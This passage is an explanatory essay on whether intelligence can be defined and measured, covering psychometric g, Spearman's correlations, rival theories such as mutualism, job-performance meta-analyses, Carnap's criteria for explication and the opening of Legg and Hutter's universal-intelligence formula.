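# Is intelligence well enough defined to measure, and could AI help define it?

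## What it would take to define intelligence

Intelligence is, roughly, the ability to learn, reason and solve problems. Psychologists have tested people for it since the early twentieth century, and computer scientists have tried to build it into machines since the 1950s. Neither group has a definition that all its members accept. People use the word "definition" for several different things, so how much this matters depends on what the definition is for.

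*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 70-odd definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from individual psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Many differ only in wording, but some contradict each other. The psychologist Anne Anastasi described intelligence as "not a single, unitary ability", while Arthur Jensen described it as "a general factor that runs through all types of performance". V. A. C. Henmon counted the knowledge a person already has, while W. F. Dearborn counted only the capacity to learn, so a scholar who could no longer learn would do well by Henmon's definition and badly by Dearborn's.

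Legg and Hutter are nonetheless optimistic. They picked out three recurring features from the list: intelligence belongs to an agent interacting with an environment, it has to do with success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these into their own definition, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they also turned into a formula called universal intelligence. They did not count how many of the definitions have each feature. Their definition also doesn't settle the disagreement between Anastasi and Jensen, since an agent could succeed in many environments by using either one ability or several.

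The psychologist Robert Sternberg remarked that, "viewed narrowly", there seem to be almost as many definitions of intelligence as experts asked. He was referring to fourteen psychologists whose views the *Journal of Educational Psychology* published in 1921 in a symposium called *Intelligence and Its Measurement*. Lewis Terman proposed the ability to carry on abstract thinking. Another contributor conceded that all such definitions are pragmatic, then settled on "the power of good responses from the point of view of truth or fact". In *Applied Intelligence*, Sternberg, Kaufman and Grigorenko also take a broader view, noting that learning from experience and adapting to the environment appear in several of the 1921 answers.

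Two years after the symposium, the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring tried to avoid the argument by defining intelligence as "what the tests test" in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*. He was writing in the *New Republic*, a general magazine, during a public row over the tests that the US Army had given its recruits in the First World War. The journalist Walter Lippmann (1922), in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, had complained in the same magazine that a test score looks like a reading from a ruler or a pair of scales but isn't one. People have learned to isolate length and weight in things as different as soldiers and bricks, but nobody had done that for intelligence.

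Boring meant his definition to serve only until observation allowed psychologists to extend it, so its fame as dogmatism is a little unfair. He called it narrow and wished that psychologists had picked a more technical word than "intelligence". His article also mentions army surgeons who scored low on the tests and were perfectly good surgeons.

Critics have still objected to the definition, which Sternberg and Kaufman call "empty and circular" in *Human abilities*. The designers of the first tests meant to measure something they already had ideas about, and if intelligence is just the score, nobody can ask whether the tests measure it well. Sternberg and colleagues also worry that a test that measured something really new would look like a bad one, because psychologists usually check a new test by comparing its scores with those of older tests. This problem applies even to Boring's modest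 version, because he recommended extending the definition by correlating other abilities with the existing tests.

### Three things called a definition

Part of this dispute is about the word "definition", which can mean three things. A dictionary definition gives the meaning of a word, and it is right if it matches how people talk. What psychologists call an operational definition is a measuring procedure, and it works if different people who follow it get the same number. A theory of what the thing is, which philosophers used to call a "real" definition, is a claim about the world that can be false. The three are easy to tell apart in the case of heat. People knew what "hot" meant long before anyone had a thermometer, and physicists had good thermometers before they worked out that heat is the motion of molecules.

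Legg and Hutter's list of definitions of intelligence mixes dictionary entries with measuring procedures and psychological theories, which makes the disagreement look larger than it is. The *American Heritage Dictionary* defines intelligence as "the capacity to acquire and apply knowledge". This does not conflict with Boring's definition of it as what the tests test, because the dictionary was reporting usage and Boring was choosing a measure. Hans Eysenck, also on the list, addressed the problem by separating three senses of the word: intelligence A for the biology of the brain, B for what shows in everyday behavior, and C for performance on tests.

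Researchers can do a good deal of research with a rough meaning and a measure, without a settled theory. Cambridge University Press' *Can we define intelligence* (2016) defends psychologists on this basis, arguing that they have agreed enough to make progress for over a century and that they revise the definition as findings come in, as other scientists do. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?*, a post from a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, makes a similar case. Mathematicians used numbers for thousands of years before set theory gave them a proper definition. Self-driving cars improved even though engineers never settled whether a car that follows a buried cable counts as one.

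The car example is less reassuring than it looks, because people disagree about what to measure for intelligence. Engineers could do without a definition because they had measures everyone accepted, such as accident rates and the share of a trip the car drove unaided.

### Carnap's tests for a good definition

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap worked out, most fully in a book of 1950, what scientists do when they take over a vague everyday word and make it exact. Carnap called this explication. The result neither reports usage nor discovers an essence. It is a proposal for how to use the word from now on, and Carnap judged such proposals by four tests:

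- Similarity: the new concept should still do the job people wanted the old one for, though it need not cover exactly the same cases.
- Exactness: the rules for using it should be clearer than before.
- Fruitfulness: it should turn up in many general laws, or connect with theories that already work.
- Simplicity: among proposals that do well on the other three, the simplest wins.

All four are matters of degree, and gaining more of one can mean losing some of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, gives his example of the whale, which people called a fish until biologists found a more useful way to classify animals. The new concept was less similar to the old one but more fruitful. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives the more recent example of "planet". New discoveries had left astronomers unsure what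 to call certain objects, and in 2006 the International Astronomical Union decided that a planet must orbit the Sun, be massive enough for gravity to pull it nearly round, and have cleared the neighborhood of its orbit. This definition kept eight of the nine existing planets and excluded Pluto.

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang applies the four tests to intelligence. To meet the similarity test, a definition must cover ordinary human beings and exclude a program that sorts lists. It must also not be so tied to human biology or history that it rules out intelligent animals or machines. An exact definition can't rely on words like "mind" or "thinking", which are no clearer than "intelligence". Researchers could use a fruitful definition to decide which features of human thought to reproduce and which to leave out. For simplicity, Wang hopes for a few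 essential features from which the rest follow. Wang admits that researchers will weigh the tests differently, so two people who accept all four can still choose different definitions.

Boring's definition is about as exact and simple as a definition can be, but it does badly on similarity. The low-scoring surgeons are one problem. Another is that the tests were written for people, so the definition gives either no answer or a very odd one for a machine or an octopus. MIRI's post starts from Legg and Hutter's definition and considers two agents that achieve equally much, one of them using far more resources. Most people would call the more efficient agent more intelligent, so MIRI divides achievement by resources used. This brings the concept closer to ordinary speech but makes it less exact and simple, because someone has to say how to add up time, energy and memory.

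Carnap held that a concept has no single correct explication. Some explications serve a given purpose better than others, and several can coexist. The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that explication changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap replied that many such problems come from the vagueness of everyday language, and that nothing is lost when they disappear. Both have a point about intelligence. Someone who wants to know whether a machine really understands will not be satisfied by a formula for its test scores, however exact. But if nobody can say what would satisfy them, it is fair to ask them for a better question.

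### Well-defined and poorly defined problems

Experimental History's *Why aren't smart people happier?*, an essay by the psychologist Adam Mastroianni, gives a useful way to say what kind of question "what is intelligence?" is. In a well-defined problem the relations between the variables are stable. Everyone agrees that it is a problem and can tell when someone has solved it. It has clear boundaries, meaning that only so much information and so many possible actions are relevant. And it is repeatable: the details may change from one case to the next, but the method of solution does not. Finding the area of a trapezoid has all four features. "Should I be a dentist or a dancer?" has none of them, and is a poorly defined problem. (Mastroianni uses the distinction to argue that IQ tests pick up skill at only the well-defined kind.)

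The question "What is intelligence?" partly has the first feature. Boring had already reported that people keep roughly the same rank from one test to another, and that children tend to keep their rank as they grow. But average scores have risen by about 15 points over a generation, and patterns found among people may not hold among machines.

Researchers have not agreed on a solution. The Cambridge University Press piece treats the question as answered well enough for science, Legg and Hutter think a single general definition is possible, and Anastasi and Jensen could look at the same test results and still disagree about what they had found. There is no agreed standard for checking a proposed definition, and no body whose vote researchers would accept, as astronomers had for "planet".

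The boundaries of intelligence are also unclear. The psychologist Cyril Burt wanted to exclude a child's zeal and industry from the measurement, whereas Sternberg and colleagues think motivation may be part of intelligence. Howard Gardner's definition includes whatever a culture values. Nobody has settled whether brain scans, animal behavior or a chess program's performance are relevant to defining intelligence.

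Defining intelligence is mostly not a repeatable task. Psychologists can give the same test a thousand times, but they are trying to define intelligence only once, and the way astronomers defined "planet" does not carry over. Carnap's criteria help in judging a proposed definition, but they are not a method for finding one.

By contrast, the question "how well did this person do on this test?" has all four features. Boring in effect replaced a poorly defined problem with a related, well-defined one. Scientists do this routinely, and it is often useful, but Strawson's complaint about changing the subject then applies.

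Mastroianni points out that most well-defined problems began as poorly defined ones. "How do we land on the moon?" made no sense to people who thought the moon was a god, and it became an engineering problem only after people learned that it was a large rock. The computer scientist Herbert Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, denied that there is any real boundary between the two kinds. Even chess, a standard example of a well-defined problem, is well defined only one move at a time, because the opponent's replies keep changing what the player has to solve. On Simon's account, most problems start out poorly structured and become well structured as someone prepares them for a solver.

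In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) called social policy problems "wicked", in contrast to the "tame" problems of science. They argued that nobody can describe wicked problems definitively, partly because a society with many different values has no objective definition of something like equity. More facts and a sensible decision may be enough to define intelligence if it is like "planet". But if it is more like "equity", as Gardner's appeal to cultural values suggests, people will go on disagreeing even when they have all the facts.

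### What the tests have in common

The best evidence for stable relations comes from correlations. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together, from −1 to 1. At 1 they rise together perfectly, at 0 there is no such pattern, and at −1 one falls as the other rises. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, even in subjects as different as French and mathematics. Researchers have since repeatedly found the same pattern in tests of mental ability. The correlations vary in size but are all positive, which psychologists call the positive manifold.

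A small example shows how they get from there to a single number. Suppose that a large group of people takes three tests, in vocabulary, arithmetic and shape puzzles, and that each pair of tests correlates at 0.5. Rescale the scores so that each test has a variance (a measure of how far people's scores spread out) of 1. The three tests then have 3 units of variance between them. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the scores that captures the largest possible share of this total. Here the three tests are on the same footing, so they get equal weights. The variance that the component captures is called its eigenvalue, and in this case it equals one test's own variance plus its correlations with the other two:

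1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2

Two units out of three is 67%, and two smaller components split the other 33% evenly. The baseline for comparison with the 67% is also 33%, because each component would account for that much if the tests did not correlate at all. Factor analysis, a related technique that models only the variance the tests share, would attribute 50% of the total variance to a single common factor in the same example.

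The general factor, or g, is the dimension that best summarizes what a set of test scores have in common. It is hard to object to g as a statistical summary. The dispute is over whether g is also a cause, some single property of the brain or mind that makes people do well or badly on all the tests.

The summary alone cannot show this. Suppose there are 150 small, unrelated abilities, all equally important, divided into three blocks of 50. Vocabulary draws on blocks one and two, arithmetic on two and three, and puzzles on one and three. Any two tests then share half of their abilities, so they correlate at 0.5, and the first component again captures 67% of the variance, even though no ability is used in all three tests. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made the general argument in the 1910s, with far larger numbers of abilities.

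Shalizi (2007) points out in *g, a Statistical Myth* that whenever all the correlations between tests are positive, there must be a general factor on which every test has a positive weight. To see how large that factor would be, Shalizi randomly generated positive correlations for five imaginary tests a thousand times. One factor described 47% of the variance on average, compared with the roughly one third that Shalizi gives as the usual figure for real intelligence tests. Arden and Zietsch (2017), in *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, raise the same objection in a debate about how intelligence evolved.

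This removes one argument for a causal g but, as Shalizi grants, does not prove that no such g exists. Spearman's original theory was testable. It held that each score was the sum of the general factor, an ability specific to that test, and noise, so the tests should no longer correlate once the general factor was accounted for. This was nearly true in Spearman's own data but not in larger and more varied data, and later psychologists added further factors to explain the remaining correlations. Showing that g is a cause would require a different kind of evidence, such as a change to a person or a machine that acted on the supposed cause and moved all the scores together.

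A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the attribute it is said to measure. Stable scores and a large first principal component do not establish construct validity, because checking it requires some idea of the attribute that does not come from the test.

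## The view that intelligence is one ability that tests already measure

Psychologists who work on mental testing are often less troubled than outsiders by the long list of definitions of intelligence. Many of them think that people differ in one very general mental ability, that it helps with nearly every task requiring thought, and that tests have measured it for a century. On this view, the exact wording of a definition matters less than the ability, which researchers found in the data before they agreed on a name for it.

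In *General Intelligence* (1904), Spearman first measured how closely various performances correlated and left the question of what they had in common for later, much as physicists had measured electricity without knowing its nature. Other investigators usually started by picking a faculty, such as attention or imagination, and then looked for what correlated with it.

One set of results came from a preparatory school of 33 boys, 22 of whom were learning music. Spearman had the boys' examination ranks in four subjects, adjusted for age, a ranking for musical ability, and a measure of how well each boy could tell apart two tones of nearly the same pitch. Every correlation was positive:

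| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |

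Spearman was most struck by the pattern of the correlations, which mostly shrink from left to right and from top to bottom. If two subjects share nothing except one common factor, the correlation between them is the product of each subject's correlation with that factor. The ratio between any two rows should then be the same in every column. The figures for classics are between 1.02 and 1.16 times those for French, which is close to a constant ratio. They are between 1.37 and 1.65 times those for music, which is less consistent, but 22 boys is a small sample.

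Spearman also allowed for errors of measurement. A teacher's impression or a quick hearing test is inexact, and this drags its correlation with anything else toward zero. To undo the effect, Spearman divided the observed correlation by a figure for how well each kind of measurement agreed with itself. In a village school, three measures of the children's senses correlated with three gradings of their intelligence at 0.38 on average. The gradings agreed with one another at 0.55 and the sensory measures at 0.25, so the corrected correlation was

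0.38 / √(0.55 × 0.25) ≈ 1

Spearman concluded that what the senses had in common was the same as what the gradings of intelligence had in common. As a check on the formula, a man and a woman fired at the same series of numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated at only 0.52, but the corrected figure came to 1.00, as it should have. The formula is sound, then, but sensitive to its inputs. If the sensory measures had agreed with one another at 0.35, the corrected correlation for the village school would have been 0.87.

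Spearman concluded that dissimilar mental tasks correlate because they all draw, to different degrees, on some "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". Later arguments about g are largely about whether it is one function or a group of them.

### The modern case

*Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994), published in the *Wall Street Journal* in December 1994, is the best-known modern statement of the view. Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray's book *The Bell Curve* had set off a public row about intelligence, and the psychologist Linda Gottfredson thought many of the book's critics were misinforming readers about the science. She defined intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning, abstract thought and learning from experience. It is broader than book learning or skill at taking tests, and shows in everyday life as "catching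 on" and working out what to do. According to Gottfredson, intelligence tests measure it well, and they all measure the same thing, whether they use words, numbers or shapes. They do not measure creativity, character or personality, and were not designed to.

Fifty-two professors signed, among them Jensen, Eysenck, Raymond Cattell and John Carroll. Gottfredson had sent out 131 invitations and received 100 replies by the deadline. Of the 48 people who declined, seven said that the statement did not represent the mainstream, 11 did not know whether it did, and 30 had other reasons. Four refused because they rejected the idea of general intelligence itself, while several others agreed with the content but disliked the format or feared for their funding. The signatures show that a good many experts held the view. They don't show how common it was, since Gottfredson chose whom to ask and nobody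 could change the wording. (Several of the statement's 25 points concern differences between racial groups, which were the angriest part of the row. The claim that intelligence is one ability does not depend on them.)

Holders of this view accept that people have separate talents. In a 1993 book, Carroll reanalyzed hundreds of older data sets and arranged mental abilities in three layers. The bottom layer contains narrow abilities, such as memory span or reading speed. The middle layer contains broad ones, including fluid ability (reasoning about unfamiliar problems) and crystallized ability (using what one has already learned). The top layer is the general factor, g, because the broad abilities also correlate with one another. This partly reconciles Anastasi and Jensen, since there can be many abilities and also something common to them all. Even some of Carroll's allies disputed the top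 layer. Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026) point out in *More Than “Just 1 g”?* that John Horn, whose work is one of the bases of the three-layer model, did not want a general factor in it.

If g depended on which tests a psychologist chose, different sets of tests would produce different g's. In 2004 Wendy Johnson and colleagues checked this by using a single group of people who took three batteries (sets of tests given together), each designed by different people. They extracted a general factor from each battery and found that the three factors correlated almost perfectly. *Still just 1 g* (2008) repeats the analysis with five batteries and 500 Dutch seamen. The conditions were unfavorable, because the batteries had many tests of perception and dexterity but few of language, and the men differed less in ability than the general population. The correlations between the general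 factors were still at least 0.95, except for those involving one short test of four very similar puzzle tasks, where the lowest was 0.77. This is the best evidence that g does not depend on the particular tests, as long as the battery is reasonably varied.

### Intelligence, achievement and expertise

Some psychologists who accept g object to Gottfredson's definition. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, argue that it lists examples of intelligence without stating the concept they share. They propose that human intelligence is a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully using perceptual-cognitive [processes]". The word "maximal" separates what people can do from what they usually do. The two are only loosely related, since intelligence test scores correlate at about 0.45 with how much intellectual activity people usually engage in.

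The word "novel" in the definition distinguishes intelligence from achievement and expertise, which resemble it. Achievement is what someone has learned in a particular field through instruction, and expertise is mastery that comes from very long practice. A bar examination measures achievement, since the candidates have studied for it. As an example of expertise, Gignac and Szodorai describe two students who practiced repeating strings of digits. Most adults can repeat about seven. After about 250 hours of practice, the students could repeat 68 and 82, and one of them later reached 106. These gains show expertise, not a comparable rise in intelligence. In a separate experiment, people who trained on digits got no better at remembering letters.

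Gignac and Szodorai also give a version of their definition for use in measurement. The task must be new to the person, the same for everyone, and have "veridical scoring", meaning right answers that experts agree on. This improves on Boring's definition because it recognizes that a test score can fail to measure intelligence. If a pupil has practiced the puzzles for a month, they are no longer new to the pupil, so the score no longer measures intelligence, even though the test is unchanged.

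Novelty is hard to apply to vocabulary, however. Gignac and Szodorai's own example of a properly scored question asks for the meaning of the word "ambiguous", which nobody can work out by fresh reasoning. Yet Sarraf and colleagues report that vocabulary tests are among the best single measures of g. Jensen explained this by arguing that learning so much over so many years is itself mentally demanding, so the size of a person's vocabulary reflects how well they have done it. This is plausible, but it means that one of the best tests of intelligence measures the results of past learning, which is close to what Gignac and Szodorai call achievement.

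### What the scores predict

Defenders of the tests also point out that the scores predict things outside the testing room. They predict school performance best. Frey and Niileksela (2026), in *When, How, and If Intelligence Testing Matters for Academic Achievement*, cite a correlation of 0.81 between children's general factor at age 11 and their overall educational attainment at 16. They also cite an analysis of 240 studies that found a correlation of 0.54 between intelligence and school grades. A more recent international analysis, cited in *Does Students’ Level of Intelligence Moderate the Relationship Between Socio-Economic Status*, puts the correlation with grades somewhat lower, at about 0.44. That paper also cites correlations of 0.61 to 0.77 for standardized test scores.

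Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences in one measure that the other accounts for. Here the share ranges from about a fifth (for a correlation of 0.44) to about two thirds (for 0.81). Grades are at the low end, probably because they also reflect homework, behavior and the habits of individual teachers. There is also evidence that schooling raises test scores somewhat, so the correlations may partly reflect that effect.

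The figures for work are much more disputed. Personnel psychologists long relied on a 1998 estimate by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, who put the correlation between general ability and job performance at 0.51. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) pools 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people. The correlation is 0.16 in the raw data and 0.22 after corrections. Taken at face value, the corrected figure means that general ability accounts for about 5% of the differences in job performance, whereas the older figure implied 26%.

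Much of the dispute is about one of those corrections. Employers can only observe the performance of people they have hired, who are usually more alike in ability than the people who applied. This similarity shrinks the correlation, so statisticians scale it up to estimate what it would be among all the applicants. The older estimate relied on a calculation that the workers studied had 67% of the spread of ability found in the whole workforce. With the standard formula, this turns a correlation of 0.25 into one of 0.36. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, argue that psychologists often made such corrections where they were inappropriate, partly because applicants for a given job vary less than the whole workforce.

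Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, reply that the difference in spread is slight and that how performance is measured matters more. Most of the studies behind the new estimates use supervisors' ratings. In one set of older data, general ability correlated at 0.27 with supervisors' ratings but at 0.49 with hands-on tests, in which workers perform parts of the job while someone scores them. In a large US Army study, the correlations were 0.15 with ratings by supervisors and peers and about 0.64 with measures of technical and soldiering proficiency that drew heavily on tests. Cucina and Hayes also found that scores on reasoning tests correlate at 0.27 with how well people shoot a handgun at a stationary target. They think it absurd that reasoning should matter more for this than for a whole job. Kulikowski, in *It takes more than meta-analysis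 to kill cognitive ability*, also calls the lower estimates premature because they rest on too many subjective decisions.

Both sides can be right if they are answering different questions. General ability predicts fairly well whether people can do a task when asked to demonstrate it, but much less well how highly their bosses rate them over the year. The first finding fits Gignac and Szodorai's emphasis on maximal capacity.

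### How tests could correlate without a single cause

None of this evidence shows whether g is a cause as well as a summary. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), which looks for a general factor in AI systems, calls the summary psychometric g and the supposed cause psychological g. Several theories explain psychometric g without assuming psychological g.

Thomson's theory is the oldest. The earlier example of 150 abilities in three blocks was arranged to give the right answer, but Thomson's model works with tests put together at random. Suppose that the mind has 100 independent elements, that each test draws on 50 of them picked by chance, and that a person's score is the sum of their strengths in those 50. A second test will use about half of the elements that the first one uses, so the two tests share about 25. If each element has a variance of 1, each score has a variance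 of 50, and the correlation is the shared part divided by the whole:

25 / √(50 × 50) = 0.5

Three such tests again give a first principal component that explains 67% of the variance. The overlap varies by chance but is nearly always between 20 and 30 elements, so the correlations are nearly always between 0.4 and 0.6. They can't be negative, because the number of shared elements can't be negative. Real tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, according to Gignac and Szodorai.

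The model also reproduces Spearman's pattern. If one test uses a share p of the elements and another uses a share q, the expected correlation between them is √p × √q. Spearman took this pattern, a product of one number for each test, as the mark of a common factor. On this model, classics would come top of the table because it uses more of the boys' elements than music does.

The agreement between batteries doesn't settle whether intelligence is one ability either. If two psychologists independently put together 20 tests each of Thomson's kind, the total scores on the two batteries would correlate at about 0.95. Each battery would cover almost the whole pool of elements, so the two totals would be nearly the same sum. The findings of Johnson and colleagues and of *Still just 1 g* are therefore evidence that varied batteries measure the same thing, but that thing could be an average over many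 abilities.

The model's weakness is that Thomson did not identify the elements or say how to find one, so it is hard to think of an experiment that would prove the model wrong. Two later theories are more specific.

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed mutualism in 2006. They suggest that abilities start out separate and help one another to grow. A child with a good memory picks up words faster, and knowing more words makes it easier to remember what people say. Suppose that two abilities would reach unrelated levels K₁ and K₂ on their own, but that each also gains a quarter of the other's level. They settle where

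x₁ = K₁ + 0.25x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + 0.25x₁

Each final level then depends on both starting limits. If the limits vary equally from person to person, the two abilities correlate at 2 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25²) = 0.47, although the model contains no general ability. On this theory, g summarizes many abilities without causing any of them, much as a price index summarizes prices.

If mutualism is right, abilities should correlate only weakly in very young children and more strongly later. A child who is ahead in one ability should later improve faster than expected in others. Researchers should also find genes or brain processes behind particular abilities, such as working memory, but none for g itself. We would not expect these results if a single cause acted on every ability from the start. The predictions about growth are hard to check because, as Gignac and Szodorai note, statistical tests of whether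 two things develop together rarely give a clear answer.

Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, is closer to Thomson's model but specifies some of the elements. Every test draws on specific skills, such as handling words or shapes, and on a group of executive processes that hold information in mind and control attention. Many different tests need the executive processes, so these account for most of the overlap. They also act as a bottleneck. If answering a question requires both sustained attention and the specific skill, someone whose attention holds for half of the questions can't score above 50% on any test, however good their vocabulary is. Among people whose attention rarely slips, only the specific skills make a difference, so a high score on one test is a weaker sign of a high score on another. The theory thus implies that tests should correlate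 more strongly among people of low ability than among those of high ability, and that tests that rely heavily on working memory should be closest to g. A single cause that raised everyone's scores in proportion would instead produce the same correlations at every level of ability.

Defenders of a causal g have several replies. Jensen thought it "inescapable" that some general property of the nervous system produced the correlations, such as the number of neurons or the speed at which they conduct signals. Gignac and Szodorai point to an experiment by Florian Schmiedek and colleagues, who gave nine tests of memory and mental speed to 101 people on 100 occasions over six months. When people did better than usual on the working memory tests, they also tended to do better on the tests of memory for events. This makes a shared resource more plausible, but a good night's sleep would have the same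 effect. Changes in a person's scores from day to day also do not explain why one person scores higher than another year after year.

The failure of memory training to improve performance on other tasks is a problem for mutualism, which predicts that practice raising one ability should help related ones. But a few hundred hours of practice by adults is a weak test of a theory about childhood. Vocabulary is a more serious problem for process overlap theory. Recalling what a word means takes little effort or concentration, so if executive processes explain why test scores correlate, it is strange that vocabulary is among the best measures of g. People may use their reasoning ability to learn words in the first place, but Sarraf and colleagues cite a careful test that failed to support this idea.

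Sarraf and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the general correlation has two sources. One is a real common cause, which is closest to fluid ability, and the other is a summary of many separate processes, which is closest to crystallized ability. Their proposal is new and parts of it look odd, but even these fairly committed believers in g no longer think that a single cause explains the whole correlation. Jensen had also conceded more than people usually remember. He thought it was a mistake to treat g as a psychological process, because it shows up only in the differences between people and can't be found by studying one person alone.

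### Problems with indisputable answers

Mastroianni's objection in Experimental History would stand even if g had a single cause. He accepts that the tests correlate and that Spearman's statistics were sound, but argues that Spearman did not really vary the tasks. Tests of vocabulary, geometry and picture-ordering look different because they use words, shapes and pictures, but they all consist of well-defined problems, since nobody could mark a test whose answers were open to dispute. He concludes that psychologists have found a general ability to solve well-defined problems, and have no evidence that it extends to questions such as how to comfort a child or whom to marry. Gignac and Szodorai in effect accept that the tests are limited to well-defined problems, because their definition includes veridical scoring, which requires answers that can be marked objectively right or wrong.

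Mastroianni uses happiness to show that the other kind of skill is different. Living a life one likes is a poorly defined problem, and if intelligence were general, intelligent people should be better at it. Mastroianni used data from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults that includes a short vocabulary test and asks people whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. Among 30,346 people surveyed across 50 years, those with higher vocabulary scores were very slightly less happy. The correlation was −0.06, which accounts for under half a percent of the variation in happiness, so the two seem almost unrelated. Other studies roughly agree. Of two pooled analyses that Mastroianni mentions, one found no relation and the other found perhaps a tiny positive one. In a large British survey, the lowest scorers were a little less happy than everyone else.

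However, happiness is a poor test of problem-solving. People often put status, money or their children ahead of their own happiness, and someone who solves the problem of getting promoted may be no happier for it. People's usual level of happiness also depends a good deal on temperament. Mastroianni thinks that once people have food, friends and relief from pain, most of what they try makes them only slightly happier, including meditation and a course on well-being. If happiness is so hard to change, it would correlate only weakly with almost any skill, and skill at solving poorly defined problems could fail the same test as IQ.

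Mastroianni also cites clever people who have behaved badly or believed absurd things, such as the chess champion Bobby Fischer, who denied the Holocaust. But a correlation well below 1 allows many exceptions. Spearman had already noted that the best musician in the school was far from the top in other subjects, although music and the other subjects were positively correlated overall.

A better approach is to check whether skills that seem to lie outside the tests correlate with IQ. The psychologist Keith Stanovich has done this for rational thinking. In one puzzle from Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought*, Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. The question is whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. More than 80% of people answer that there is no way to tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married.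 The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Most people can work this out once someone tells them to consider both cases, but people with high IQs are only slightly more likely than others to do so without the hint.

Stanovich coined the word "dysrationalia" for thinking irrationally despite adequate intelligence. Resistance to this kind of mental laziness correlates with IQ at about 0.20 to 0.30, and knowledge of the tools of good reasoning, such as probability and the use of control groups, at about 0.25 to 0.35. Both are well below the usual correlation of 0.45 to 0.50 between mental tests, though short tests of rationality are probably less reliable, which would lower their correlations somewhat.

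This supports Mastroianni's claim that IQ tests miss something important, but not Mastroianni's explanation. The puzzle about Jack and Anne is well defined, with fixed rules and one provable answer, but people solving it get no warning that the obvious answer is wrong. So some skills at well-defined problems are only weakly related to IQ, and a different distinction must separate what the tests capture from what they miss, perhaps the one between what people can do and what they do without prompting.

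Tests of complex problem solving more closely resemble the messy problems of everyday life. A person might have to keep a simulated factory or town running, learning by trial and error how its many quantities affect one another. Matthias Stadler and colleagues pooled 47 studies of such tasks in 2015 and found an average correlation with intelligence of 0.43, about the same as the correlation between ordinary mental tests. This result counts against a sharp divide between well-defined and poorly defined problems, because the players do not know at the start which information is relevant. Mastroianni could reply that the simulation still has fixed rules and a score. But that reply would apply to any task with a score, leaving no way to test the claim that g applies only to well-defined problems.

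Wisdom is harder still to compare with IQ. Some researchers measure it by asking people to describe themselves, and others have judges rate people's advice about difficult situations in life. IQ's correlation with either measure depends heavily on what the researcher counts as wise.

Job performance can help test whether general ability matters for poorly defined problems, without relying on a psychologist's puzzle. Doing a job well over a year is poorly defined because the goals shift and colleagues disagree about what matters, whereas a hands-on test has set tasks and a marking scheme. General ability predicts scores on the hands-on test about twice as well as it predicts supervisors' ratings, as Mastroianni would expect. But supervisors see only part of what their staff do, and they have favorites, so their ratings could be a bad measure of a skill that general ability does help with.

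Gottfredson predicted the opposite, that a high IQ helps more as situations become more "novel, ambiguous, changing, unpredictable". The older studies of job performance supported this, since general ability seemed to matter most in complex jobs. Cucina and Hayes observe that American jobs have become more complex while the estimated correlation between ability and job performance has fallen, and take this as a reason to distrust the new estimates. It could just as well be a reason to doubt that general ability matters more in complex work, because that claim rests on the older studies, whose corrections are in dispute.

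## The view that mathematics can define intelligence for any agent

IQ scores and g both describe how people compare with one another, so neither means much for a single machine. Some computer scientists have tried to define intelligence mathematically, with no reference to people. In the best-known attempt, *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then expressed each part of that definition mathematically.

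### Building the formula

Legg and Hutter start with an agent and an environment that take turns sending signals. The environment sends an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent replies with an action. In their example, someone tosses two coins and a player guesses how many will land heads up. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and a right guess earns a reward of $1. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, but a clever player would notice if the coins were biased and change the guess. Legg and Hutter think nearly any game, problem or test fits this scheme.

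The reward takes the place of an instruction. A trainer can't tell a dog what to do, but can give it treats until it learns what the trainer wants. The same method suits a machine that knows no language.

The letter π stands for the agent and μ for an environment. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. Legg and Hutter allow only environments where the total reward never exceeds 1, so V always lies between 0 and 1.

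To cover a "wide range", they include every environment that a computer program could simulate. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all have equal weight, and Legg and Hutter give the most weight to simple ones. They measure an environment's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, K(μ), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A long record of coin tosses usually has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ (a Greek capital upsilon), is the weighted total:

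Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

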